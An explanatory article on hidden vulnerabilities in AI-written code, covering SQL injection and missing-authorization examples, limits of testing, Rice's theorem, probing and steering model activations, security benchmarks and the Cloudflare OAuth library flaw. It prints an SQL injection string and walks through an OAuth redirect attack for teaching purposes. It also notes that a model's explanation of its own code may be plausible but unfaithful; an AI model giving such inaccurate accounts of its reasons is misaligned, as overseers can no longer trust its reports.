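# Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Written Code and the Limits of Explaining Them

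## How a working function can be unsafe

Programmers now widely use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write code. Much of this code runs correctly, but some of the working code also contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner meant to prevent. For example, an online shop's search function can correctly find every customer's orders and still show them to a stranger who types certain characters into the search box.

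Programmers test function and security separately. A functional test checks that a program gives the expected output on chosen inputs, while a security test checks that it withstands a particular kind of hostile input or misuse. A program can therefore pass every functional test and still fail a security test. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) found that this happened with 29.2% of the working samples from four publicly downloadable models.

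In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) observed that developers seldom trained code models with security as a benchmark. They often trained them toward benchmarks that test whether code works, such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Ji and colleagues thought this might make security a lower priority during training, though they also complained that outsiders knew too little about training data and the models' internal workings to say much about causes.

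Someone who finds a flaw can still ask where it is, why the model wrote it, whether anything inside the model distinguished the unsafe code from safe code, and who put it into the program. Each question requires different evidence, and some flaws leave very little.

### One lookup, written two ways

The standard example is a database lookup. Programs put questions to databases in a language called SQL, and such a question is a query. The flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software weakness that the American non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. The example in MITRE's *CWE-89* is a page on which a logged-in user searches for items that he or she owns. Simplified, the unsafe code looks like this:

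```
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
        + "' AND itemname = '" + item + "'"
run(query)
```

The plus signs join pieces of text. If a user called wiley searches for a lamp, the database receives a request for all items whose owner is 'wiley' and whose name is 'lamp', which is what the programmer wanted. The safer version has question marks, called placeholders, where the user's text would go, and hands that text over separately:

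```
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
run(query, user, item)
```

Here is how the two behave when wiley is logged in.

| What wiley types | Joined text | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| `lamp`, which wiley owns | wiley's lamp | wiley's lamp |
| `chair`, which only someone else owns | nothing | nothing |
| `O'Reilly biography`, which wiley owns | an error | wiley's book |
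| `name' OR 'a'='a` | every item of every user | nothing |

A programmer testing the feature would probably try the lamp and the chair, and both versions pass. Trying the chair looks like a security test, since it confirms that wiley cannot see other people's things.

The last row shows the attack. In the joined version, the quotation mark after `name` closes the text early, and the database treats what follows as part of the query. The condition is now true if the owner is wiley and the item is called "name", or if the letter a equals the letter a. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition holds for every row in the table, not only for wiley's items. MITRE notes that on databases that accept several commands at once, an attacker can use the same flaw to delete the table's contents.

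Placeholders prevent this because the programmer fixes the structure of the query before any user text arrives. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the database can then always tell code from data. It searches for an item whose name is exactly that odd string and finds none. The advice to use placeholders is old and easy to find. Python's *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, a change to the language's documentation, warns against building queries by joining text.

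The O'Reilly row shows an ordinary input from an honest user that breaks the joined version. A functional test with an apostrophe in it would have revealed that something was wrong, but not what, and a programmer could make that test pass without removing the vulnerability. One tempting repair is to strip apostrophes out of the input, but MITRE points out that the program would then record the wrong name. Another is to mark special characters by hand so that the database ignores them. MITRE says this can help but will not make the application secure, and OWASP strongly discourages it.

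Placeholders can stand for values, but OWASP notes that they cannot stand for table or column names. When a user's choice has to affect one of these names, the program should check the choice against a fixed list of permitted names.

### Flaws with no line to point at

In the joined query, a reviewer can point to the plus signs that create the flaw. Many other flaws are visible in the same way. For example, a program that protects stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data, has a line that uses MD5, and the repair is to replace that line.

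Other flaws come from missing code. If the condition on the owner is deleted from the placeholder version, the query becomes `SELECT * FROM items WHERE itemname = ?`. SQL injection is still impossible, and every line is correct SQL in good style, but any user can now look up anybody's items because nothing limits the search to the person logged in. Every functional test still passes if the test database has only one user. MITRE lists this weakness as *CWE-862*, Missing Authorization, which means that the program does not check whether a user is allowed to access something before providing it.

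In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) similarly group flaws by how they are fixed. Some require replacing code. For instance, a program that loads data with Python's pickle format, which can run code hidden in the data, should use the plainer JSON format instead. Others require adding code, such as a check on the length or content of an input.

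Al Mamun and Uddin give an AI-written example of the second sort. They gave the model Qwen3-Coder-30B a task from CWEval, a benchmark with both functional and security tests. The task was to write a function that stores a user's value in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that a web server sends before a page. The model's function stored the value, returned the header and passed the functional tests, but it never checked the value for line breaks. A header ends where its line ends, so an attacker could add header lines by putting a line break in the value. All five samples that the researchers drew had this vulnerability. Their own system produced a safe version, which rejects any value with a line break and stores any other value with practically the same assignment.

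That last detail matters for anyone who hopes to explain a flaw by highlighting the line that causes it. Many tools for explaining the output of AI models score each word or line by how much it contributed to a verdict, then colour those with high scores. This could work well for the joined query. In the header function, though, the only thing to colour is the assignment, which is in the safe version too. At best, such a tool could mark where a check is missing, and to do that it would need information about what should be there.

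The code alone often doesn't show which checks it needs, either. A lookup with no owner condition is a serious flaw in a list of private orders but fine in a public catalogue. It depends on what the system's owner meant to forbid, which may not be stated in the program or in the request that led to it. The header task, for example, does not mention line breaks. When Al Mamun and Uddin searched the CWE catalogue using only CWEval's task descriptions, the right weakness was among the first five results only 47.1% of the time.

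Omissions of this kind are much older than AI. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work at night while the central computers were busy. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip. The machines held the key, so they could check the PIN by themselves. Then a criminal with a card-writing device changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. The encryption and the PIN check both worked, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number, and inspecting each part separately would not have revealed the omission.

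These weaknesses are not rare. Each year, MITRE ranks types of software weakness, called CWEs, by how common and severe they are in recent CVE records, each of which identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* draws on 39,080 of these records. It ranks SQL injection second and Missing Authorization fourth, up from ninth the year before.

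### Why more tests do not settle the matter

Testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra reached this much-quoted conclusion in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each number can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, so a tester who treats the circuit as a closed box can only try a sample. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications during its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

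Taken literally, that claim is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only finitely many inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. Computers have also become faster. At a billion multiplications a second, testing Dijkstra's circuit exhaustively would take about seven months. But exhaustive testing is still impractical for a search box. An ordinary keyboard can produce roughly 3.6 × 10^39 different twenty-character strings, and trying them all at the same speed would take around 10^23 years.

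For many engineering purposes, testing a sample of inputs is good enough. If a fraction p of ordinary inputs triggers some fault, then n tests drawn at random from ordinary use will find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a billion, a million tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding the fault, but ordinary users will hardly ever meet it either.

This reasoning fails against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. If one bad string exists and the attacker can work out what it is, p no longer matters. Anderson and Needham describe this as the difference between programming Murphy's computer, which fails by chance, and programming Satan's, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

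Functional tests also often miss vulnerabilities because they check for intended behaviour. Wysopal (2003), in *Learning Security QA from the Vulnerability Researchers*, pictures a program's design and its actual behaviour as two overlapping circles. Testers look for parts of the design that the program fails to implement, but vulnerabilities tend to be in the area outside the design, among things the program does that nobody intended. For example, testing that a login page accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one doesn't check for a mistake in the code that reads data from the network. Wysopal recommends negative testing, which means feeding the program input that no sensible user would type, such as a username of 50,000 characters.

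Fuzzing automates this by running the program on very many generated inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Fuzzers have a good record of finding flaws that cause crashes. A fuzzer that tried stray apostrophes would probably also find the joined query, since those cause errors. It would miss the lookup without an owner condition, because each query succeeds and returns well-formed results. Only someone who knows who owns the items could tell that anything is wrong.

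Security tests fill some of this gap, but they also check only a sample of cases. Al Mamun and Uddin's system picks one likely weakness for each task and writes a test for it. In a task about log entries, the test supplies a message containing a line break and a tab and checks that neither remains. Passing shows that the function handles those characters, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that the test doesn't check for.

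### Rice's theorem

Static analysis tools examine code for flaws without running it. University of Washington (2014) lecture notes list static analysis with testing, proof and peer review among the usual ways to improve software. It can consider all inputs at once, which no set of tests can do. But the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that it has a mathematical limit.

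A course reading from Grinnell College (2022) states the theorem for any property P of programs that meets two conditions. First, P is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others do not. Second, P depends only on behaviour, so two programs that accept exactly the same inputs either both have P or both lack it. Any such P is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has P.

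The lookup example helps show why. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program ever reveals another user's items. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result and then reveals everyone's items. If A eventually stops, the new program leaks. If A runs for ever, the new program never reaches the leak. Someone could therefore use the checker to find out whether A stops on i. Deciding that for every program and input is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

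Even if we banned programs that run forever, no algorithm could decide, for every remaining program, whether it ever outputs something forbidden. This follows from *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), which concerns the set of all values that a function can produce. Its result still holds for functions that always return an answer.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't rule out knowing whether a particular program is secure, though people sometimes read it that way. Rice himself added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". A person or a tool can still prove that a given program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. LessWrong's *Rice's Theorem* adds that a procedure may work for a large class of programs even if it doesn't work for all of them.

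The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a file builds a query by joining strings. A simple tool can answer that question every time, but the answer doesn't establish whether the program is safe. A tool that flags every joined query will flag some harmless ones, where all the pieces are fixed text, and won't detect the missing owner condition. In general, a static analyser has to raise some false alarms, miss some flaws or give no answer in some cases, and its designers choose the mixture. An AI model that reviews code is also an algorithm, so the same limit applies however good it becomes.

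### Four things to consult

Suppose a model wrote the lookup without its owner condition, the code went into use, and someone complained. An investigator can consult four things.

| Source of evidence | Question it could answer | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Where is the flaw? | A missing check has no line, and the code may not state the policy it breaks |
| The model's activations | Did the model register the flaw? | Researchers need access to the model's internals and a way to read them |
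| The model's self-report | Why was it written this way? | A plausible reason may not be the real one |
| The provenance | Who introduced it? | Someone has to have kept the record |

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote a piece of code, when, and in answer to what request. It can overturn what the other evidence seems to show. For example, the finished code looks the same whether the model included the owner condition in its first draft and a developer deleted it a week later to make a test pass, or the request said that the catalogue was public.

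A self-report is a model's statement about its own code, its reasons or its confidence. Siddiq and colleagues separate three abilities: stating how likely the code is to be secure, recognising a known type of weakness in it, and giving a reason for having written it that way. A model could do well at one and badly at another. The researchers ask the model for its confidence in a separate request, after it has finished the code. The model is therefore assessing a finished text, much as it might assess someone else's, and its answer need not draw on whatever process produced its own code.

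This is why researchers ask for faithful explanations, which give the factors that produced the output. An explanation can be well written and correct about security without being faithful. One way to check is to change the supposed factor. If a model's explanation for leaving out the owner condition is that the request described a public catalogue, an experimenter can change the request to describe private orders and have the model write the code again. If the condition is still missing, the stated reason probably did not cause the omission.

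A model's activations, also called its hidden state, are the numbers it computes internally while it reads or writes text. A language model splits text into small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each piece, often several thousand long. We call one such list h. Nobody can read h directly, so researchers have developed several tools for extracting information from it.

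A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. To build one for security, researchers collect code samples labelled safe or unsafe, record the activations h for each, and fit a list of weights w and a number b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for unsafe code and close to 0 for safe code. (The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.) If the probe then does well on samples it was not fitted to, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. In this limited sense, the model may have "registered" a flaw. This result does not show that the model uses the information when it writes code. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies unsafe code in the samples, such as programming language or function length.

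Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activation space influences what the model writes. Researchers first look for a concept direction, along which a property such as code security varies. A simple way to get one is to subtract the average of h over unsafe samples from its average over safe samples. They then replace h with h + αv while the model is writing, where v is this difference and α sets the strength of the steering. If the code becomes safer as α grows, the direction has some effect on what the model writes, which a probe could not have established. Strong steering may damage the code in other ways, so functional tests are necessary here too.

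Unlike probes and concept directions, a sparse autoencoder does not need the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a second network trained to approximate h as a sum of many features, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where each d is a fixed direction and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h and penalises having many features active at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given piece of text. People then look at the passages in which a feature is active and try to say what they have in common. They might label a feature "SQL injection" if it is active mostly on database queries made of joined text, but the label is a guess, and the feature may turn out to respond to quotation marks.

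## Tests that measure function and security together

To find out how often a model's working code is unsafe, researchers have to run a functional test and a security test on the same program. But Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) found that most existing studies measured security and functional correctness separately, on different datasets.

Testing function and security separately can make a model look better than it is. Code that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so it does well on a test of security alone. Tests of function often consist of algorithmic puzzles that don't involve security. A model could score well on both and still write unsafe code whenever it has to handle files or passwords.

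### Two tests for one function

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests code for both function and security. It has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of weakness. For each task, the model receives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. The description includes security-relevant details, such as that a web address comes from a user, but contains no hint that the code should be secure.

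The security test runs the function on an input designed to trigger one particular weakness. Sometimes the output is enough to show whether the function has that weakness. For code that an attacker could make run indefinitely, the test sets a time limit. For C programs that might read memory they shouldn't, it uses an address sanitizer, which reports any illegal access.

The researchers also had to show that the security tests were fair, so they wrote at least two solutions to every task. One passes both the functional and security tests, which proves that a safe solution exists. Another passes only the functional test, which proves that a programmer who ran just that test could accept flawed code.

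### From two pass rates to a gap

The usual score on such benchmarks is pass@1, the share of programs that pass the functional tests when the model has one attempt at each task. Secure-pass@1 is the share that pass both the functional and the security tests. Both scores are calculated over all the programs, including those that fail the functional tests.

For example, in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) report CWEval scores for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model that wrote the unchecked header function described earlier. They then look for warning signs in its hidden state. The table's last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

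| Language | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Gap | Flawed share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 88.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 points | 36% |
| C | 61.7% | 33.3% | 28.4 points | 46% |

Out of 25 Python programs, 22 would work and 14 of those would also be secure. The other 8, or 36% of the working programs, would be insecure.

The functionality-security gap is the chance that a request produces code that works but is unsafe. The flawed share, which researchers call the conditional vulnerability rate, is the chance that a working program is unsafe. The flawed share matters more to a developer who throws away code that doesn't work. Al Mamun and Uddin's figure of 29.2% is a flawed share. The two measures can rank languages in opposite orders. Qwen3-Coder's gap is smaller in C than in Python, but only because fewer of its C programs work.

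Some studies also give the model several attempts. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, the chance that k programs drawn at random include at least one that passes is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 2 out of 100 programs are both working and secure. The task then scores 2% with one attempt and about 75% with fifty. A high score with fifty attempts means that the model can write a secure solution, but a developer would still have to recognise which one it was.

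### Whole backends and existing projects

CWEval's functions are only about ten lines long. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing complete web backends, the server code that handles users' requests. Each of its 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, must be built in 14 different frameworks, which are toolkits for writing web servers, for a total of 392 tasks.

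After the functional tests, the researchers ran attacks written by security experts against each program. Most of the attacks use ordinary requests that any visitor could send. For a calculator application, the functional test sends 3 + 4 − 2 and checks that the answer is 5. A model can pass this test by giving the user's text to Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, but then an attacker can send code instead of a sum. Another attack sends a calculation so large that it ties up the server. The researchers also inspected the files and database that a program left behind, looking for badly stored passwords.

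A program counted as secure only if every attack failed. OpenAI's o1 had the highest functional score of the 11 models, 62%, but only 31% of its programs both worked and withstood the attacks. Across the models, around half of the working programs were vulnerable to at least one attack. Vero and colleagues describe their security score as an upper bound, because a program that withstands every attack may still have a flaw that nobody tried to exploit.

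Programmers add to existing projects more often than they start new ones. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code. They used it to test coding agents, which are models that can open files, run commands and revise their work.

To make a task, the researchers found a human-written feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. They took the project's code from before the fix, removed the feature and had an agent write it. The project's existing tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether the agent's version has the same vulnerability.

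One of the tasks involves a function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. If an account has no usable password, the safe version runs a dummy check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answers, but an attacker could time them to learn which usernames exist.

This agent passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions failed the security tests. Telling it which weakness to avoid raised the joint score only to 15.1%, while the functional score fell to 55.4%.

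These numbers are alarming, but they don't measure how often agents write unsafe code in everyday work, because every task is one that a human programmer got wrong. The original human code would score zero on security. The models also all date from 2025.

### Thirty-two models over three generations

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran CWEval on 32 models from seven families to see whether newer models do better. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private. The other five families, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run their models. The researchers tested three successive flagship models from each family, along with smaller or cheaper "compact" models where these existed. They generated 100 programs per task with each model, for a total of 380,800. None of the prompts asked for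 secure code.

In every family, the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest did. But no family closed the gap. With one attempt per task, the gap for the newest flagships ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI improved most on this measure. Its gap was 30 points with GPT-4o, and all of the improvement came with GPT-5 in 2025, which cut the gap to about 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow it further.

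Google's models improved on one measure of security but barely changed on another. Their functional score rose from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The joint score rose by about as much, so the gap between them only shrank from about 31 points to 28, a change that was not statistically significant. But the flawed share of working code fell from about 45% (31 out of 69) to about 30% (28 out of 94), so a developer who kept only the working programs would have ended up with noticeably safer code.

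With fifty attempts, Google's gap did narrow significantly. Every family's gap narrowed significantly with one attempt, with fifty, or with both. However, the middle flagships from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had wider gaps than their predecessors with fifty attempts, so upgrading to one of them could have reduced security.

Compact models had the wider gap in eight of the nine comparisons where they differed significantly from their flagship. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is six months newer, so this may reflect its age more than its size.

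### Weaknesses that persisted and weaknesses that returned

Two weaknesses hardly improved, and both involve line breaks. In log injection, a program copies a user's message into a log without removing line breaks, which lets the user forge extra entries. HTTP response splitting is the same mistake in a web header, as in Qwen3-Coder's header function. For almost every model, nearly all the working solutions to these tasks were flawed. Models seem able to avoid the mistake, since more than half of GPT-5's working header functions were secure. OpenAI's next generation lost part of that gain.

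Other flaws appeared in newer models after older ones had avoided them. In one group of tasks, the danger is that an attacker uses up the computer's resources. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek solved these tasks with a plain text search. The newest ones treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different pieces of text. This makes the search more flexible, but it also lets an attacker supply a pattern and a text that take extremely long to match.

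OpenAI's newest models also wrote some code that read past the end of a block of memory, which GPT-4o's working solutions never did. Among the newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated this error.

Many weaknesses became rarer. Cross-site scripting, in which text from one user runs as code in another user's browser, disappeared from the working solutions of OpenAI's flagship model but stayed at the maximum in Qwen's models.

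The programming language often made a large difference to how many working solutions were flawed. On tasks that involve checking a digital signature, 73% of working Go solutions were flawed, compared with only 4% of Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted signing method, while the Go solutions usually accepted more methods than they should. Python did worse on tasks that load data from outside, where 80% of working solutions were flawed, mostly because models used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. None of the working JavaScript solutions were flawed on these tasks, because the JavaScript loader is safe by default. These scores therefore partly measure how safe the available libraries are.

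The results for individual weaknesses are less certain than the overall trend, because several are based on only one or two tasks. CWEval has also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen its tasks in training. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that this could inflate the overall improvement but can't explain the weaknesses that persisted or returned.

### An earlier, gloomier study

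The title of their paper is a reply to *Smarter, but Not Safer*, in which Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues studied four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama. Cannavale's team concluded that GPT and Claude had improved only marginally on security and that Llama had stagnated.

Both teams used CWEval, so the tasks and tests can't explain much of their disagreement. Their results for GPT nearly agree. With one attempt per task, the gap fell from 36.0 to 14.4 points in the earlier study and from 30 to 13 in the later one. Cannavale and colleagues based their main results on ten attempts, which may partly explain why they call the improvement marginal. They also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers, to make it comparable with older versions. The later study left reasoning on in the newer GPT models.

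The two studies do disagree about open-weight models, apparently because they tested different ones. Llama was the only open-weight family in the earlier study, and its last version, Llama 4 Scout, was also a different size from the three before it. Scout had a gap of 29.6 points, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, while all five open-weight families in the later study narrowed theirs. Whether a model's weights are public is therefore a poor guide to how secure its code will be.

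### Veracode's flat averages

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, has published regular results since 2025, using different tasks and a different way of judging the code. The results hardly changed for most of that time. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported secure code on 55% of tasks. That summer, its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average at 56%, compared with 55% in the first report.

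Veracode has each model complete 80 functions, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages, then runs its own static analyser on them. It checks that the code compiles but not that it does what the prompt described, so its score is not a secure-pass rate. The average also combines very different results for the four weaknesses. In the summer report, models passed 87% of tasks on weak cryptography and 83% on SQL injection, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection.

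On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced its first meaningful gain, with the average score reaching 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but a year earlier it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025). The best score had therefore risen by only one point, and the gain was mostly in the average.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed that the autumn figures are inconsistent. The 18 models on the leaderboard do average 62%, but the pass rates for the four weaknesses average only 50.4%. Three of those four rates had barely changed since the summer, and the rate for cross-site scripting had risen only from 15% to 18%.

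The breakdowns probably include older models. The summer report has the same problem. The 11 models on its leaderboard average 56%, but its breakdown gives averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models, which would be impossible if it covered only those 11. Veracode had tested over 150 models by the spring. If 150 older models averaged 49.3%, as the summer breakdown suggests, adding 18 new ones at 62% would give about 50.6%, very close to the autumn figure.

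If this is right, the flat breakdowns don't show how the new models performed. The 18 new models would have to pass about 40% of the cross-site scripting tasks to lift the overall rate for that weakness from 15% to 18%. For log injection, they would need to pass only about 14%. These rough estimates are consistent with a real improvement on cross-site scripting and almost none on log injection.

### Different tasks or a different judge?

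Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between Veracode's and CWEval's results on cross-site scripting. CWEval's descriptions have to make the security-relevant part of the task clear, while Veracode deliberately avoids obvious cases. A model might handle untrusted text safely when the task makes clear that the text is untrusted, but fail when the only clue is a variable's name. Veracode argues that a model writing a single function cannot determine whether a variable contains a user's text, and calls this an architectural limitation. That seems too strong, because CWEval's tasks are also single functions, and OpenAI's flagship learned to avoid the flaw on them.

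For log injection, the results agree despite the different tasks and judges. That makes it hard to blame the low scores on either.

Any score that relies on static analysers includes their false alarms and misses. Peng and colleagues give the example of a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, that is meant to find inadequate checks on web addresses by looking for a few particular ways of comparing text. It flagged two unsafe functions, missed two others that were only slightly different, and flagged a safe one.

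Code analysers can miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and people found it in 73.84%. Analysers can also fail on incomplete code. CyberSecEval, an older benchmark, includes 1,916 samples that its analyser had flagged as vulnerable. When Peng and colleagues reran the analyser on them, it flagged only 562, because many were fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies.

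Veracode says it chose four weaknesses that its tool classifies accurately. The tool ignores the order in which statements run and which branch a program follows, so it could misclassify a function that makes its input safe in an unusual way. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs scanning, though this doesn't make its figures wrong.

A failed security test is better evidence of a vulnerability than an analyser's warning, because the program has actually misbehaved. Passing is weaker evidence that the code is secure, because each CWEval task tests for only one weakness.

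Adding tests can greatly change the score. In *DualGauge*, Pathak (2025) used an average of 6.6 security tests per task. GPT-5 passed the functional tests on 45.42% of tasks but passed all functional and security tests on only 5.99%. It passed nearly half of the individual security tests but seldom passed every one for a given task.

Some of that drop may come from the judge, an AI model that reads the record of each run and decides whether the program behaved securely. Pathak compared its verdicts on a sample of 150 runs with verdicts made by hand. Of the judge's positive verdicts, 91% were right (its precision), and it found 78% of the true positives (its recall). If the judge wrongly fails a program on even one test, the whole task counts as a failure.

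Security tests written by people can also be too strict. A test that accompanies a bug fix may check for that particular fix and reject a different solution that is equally safe. Zhao and colleagues therefore reviewed all of SusVibes' security tests by hand and rewrote the ones that depended on how the original programmer had fixed the problem.

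## A reviewed login library with a missing check

Developers who use AI at work often rely on a person to read the code and catch the model's mistakes, a step that benchmarks leave out before running their tests. In early 2025, the internet company Cloudflare released workers-oauth-provider, a library that programmers can add to their services to handle logins and permissions. Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the library and experienced engineers reviewed it, but it lacked one of the best-known checks in its field.

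Cloudflare (2025) said in the project's readme that its engineers had "thoroughly reviewed" Claude's output, with careful attention to security and the relevant standards. They then made many improvements, mostly by prompting Claude again. Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the work, added that this was not "vibe coding", which means accepting an AI's code without reading it. He said security experts had compared every line with the relevant RFCs, the documents that define internet standards.

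Varda said he had been an AI sceptic who started the project expecting to laugh at terrible code, and was shocked when the code looked good. He invited readers to check this in the commit history, the project's log of changes, which includes many of his prompts. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Varda's estimate that the library took a few days with AI and would have taken weeks or months by hand. Varda also called the project "a pretty ideal use case", because the standard and the platform were well known and the specification was clear.

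### Why the return address matters

OAuth is a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. Suppose Ana wants a printing website to fetch her pictures from a photo service. The photo service runs an OAuth server. The printing site has registered with it in advance and listed the addresses to which the server may send people back. The process then has four steps:

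1. The printing site sends Ana's browser to the OAuth server. The request contains the site's ID and a return address, known as the redirect URI.
2. Ana logs in and agrees to share her pictures.
3. The server sends her browser to the return address with a short-lived code attached.
4. The printing site sends this code to the server and receives an access token, which lets it fetch the pictures.

The printing site's ID is not a secret, so anyone can write a link that contains it and their own return address. If the server doesn't check that address against the list of registered ones, it may send Ana's code to a stranger.

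*OAuth 2.0 redirect URI validation*, a guide from the OAuth software company Connect2id, tells developers to accept only redirect addresses identical to a registered one. Some servers accept any address that fits a pattern, which is risky because an attacker may be able to construct one that fits.

### CVE-2025-4143

An OAuth server should check the return address twice, once when handling the request for permission and again when exchanging the code for a token. Cloudflare's library made only the second check. In its security advisory, included in OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), Cloudflare called the missing one "the much more important check". By the time of the exchange, Ana's browser has already delivered the code, so confirming then that an address is on the list does not show where the code went.

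An attack works only if Ana has already approved the printing site. The attacker must then lure her to a malicious page, which sends her browser to the OAuth server with the printing site's ID and the attacker's address. If the server asks for her permission again, she can refuse. But many services don't ask again for a site the user has already approved, so the code could go straight to the attacker, who might then be able to impersonate her. The library let the services built on it decide whether to ask again, so the flaw did not expose all of them.

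Cloudflare rated the severity at 6.0 out of 10, which counts as medium. The attack was difficult and needed particular conditions, but it could have exposed confidential information. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), dates the disclosure to 30 April 2025 and does not identify who found the flaw. The next day, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Cloudflare fixed the flaw in version 0.0.5. There was no workaround, so developers on earlier versions had to update.

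The record classifies the flaw as CWE-601, Open Redirect, which means that a site forwards people to an address it should not trust. The cause was a missing check, much like the missing line-break check in Qwen3-Coder's header function. Ordinary use would not have revealed it, because an honest printing site always sends its own registered address, and logging in then works the same way with or without the check. Claude had also written tests for the library, and Varda was pleased with them, but evidently none of them sent an unregistered address to check that the server refused it.

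A second flaw, made public at the same time, affected PKCE, an extra safeguard in which the program that starts a login makes up a secret and has to produce it again when it exchanges the code. Someone who has stolen only the code should be unable to use it. The library included PKCE, but according to OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), an attacker could make the library skip the check. Cloudflare rated this flaw 5.3. A reviewer who looked for either check would have found it somewhere in the code, but would still have had to work out whether it ran every time it was needed.

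### What the prompts can explain

The commit history is useful for flaws that Varda noticed. For example, he asked Claude to encrypt some of the data that the library stores with each permission, so that only someone with a valid token could read it. Claude's code encrypted the data's key with a second key, which it computed by hashing the token (scrambling it in a way that is impractical to reverse). But the library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it beside the encrypted key, so anyone who obtained the stored records could have decrypted all of the data.

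Varda explained the problem in his next prompt. Claude then switched to a deliberately slow method meant for weak passwords, which long random tokens don't need, so Varda told it which method to use instead. Another time, he found that Claude's code kept a "backup" of the encryption key in the same record as the encrypted data, which defeated the purpose of encrypting it. He wrote in his commit message, "Clearly it is still important to security-review Claude's code!"

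In these cases an outsider can see what Varda asked for, what Claude produced and how the flaw was found. An outsider can also use the log to check who was responsible for a decision. For example, the library sends headers that let web pages from any site read its replies, which browsers normally prevent. A suspicious reader might blame the AI for this, but the log shows that the engineers chose it.

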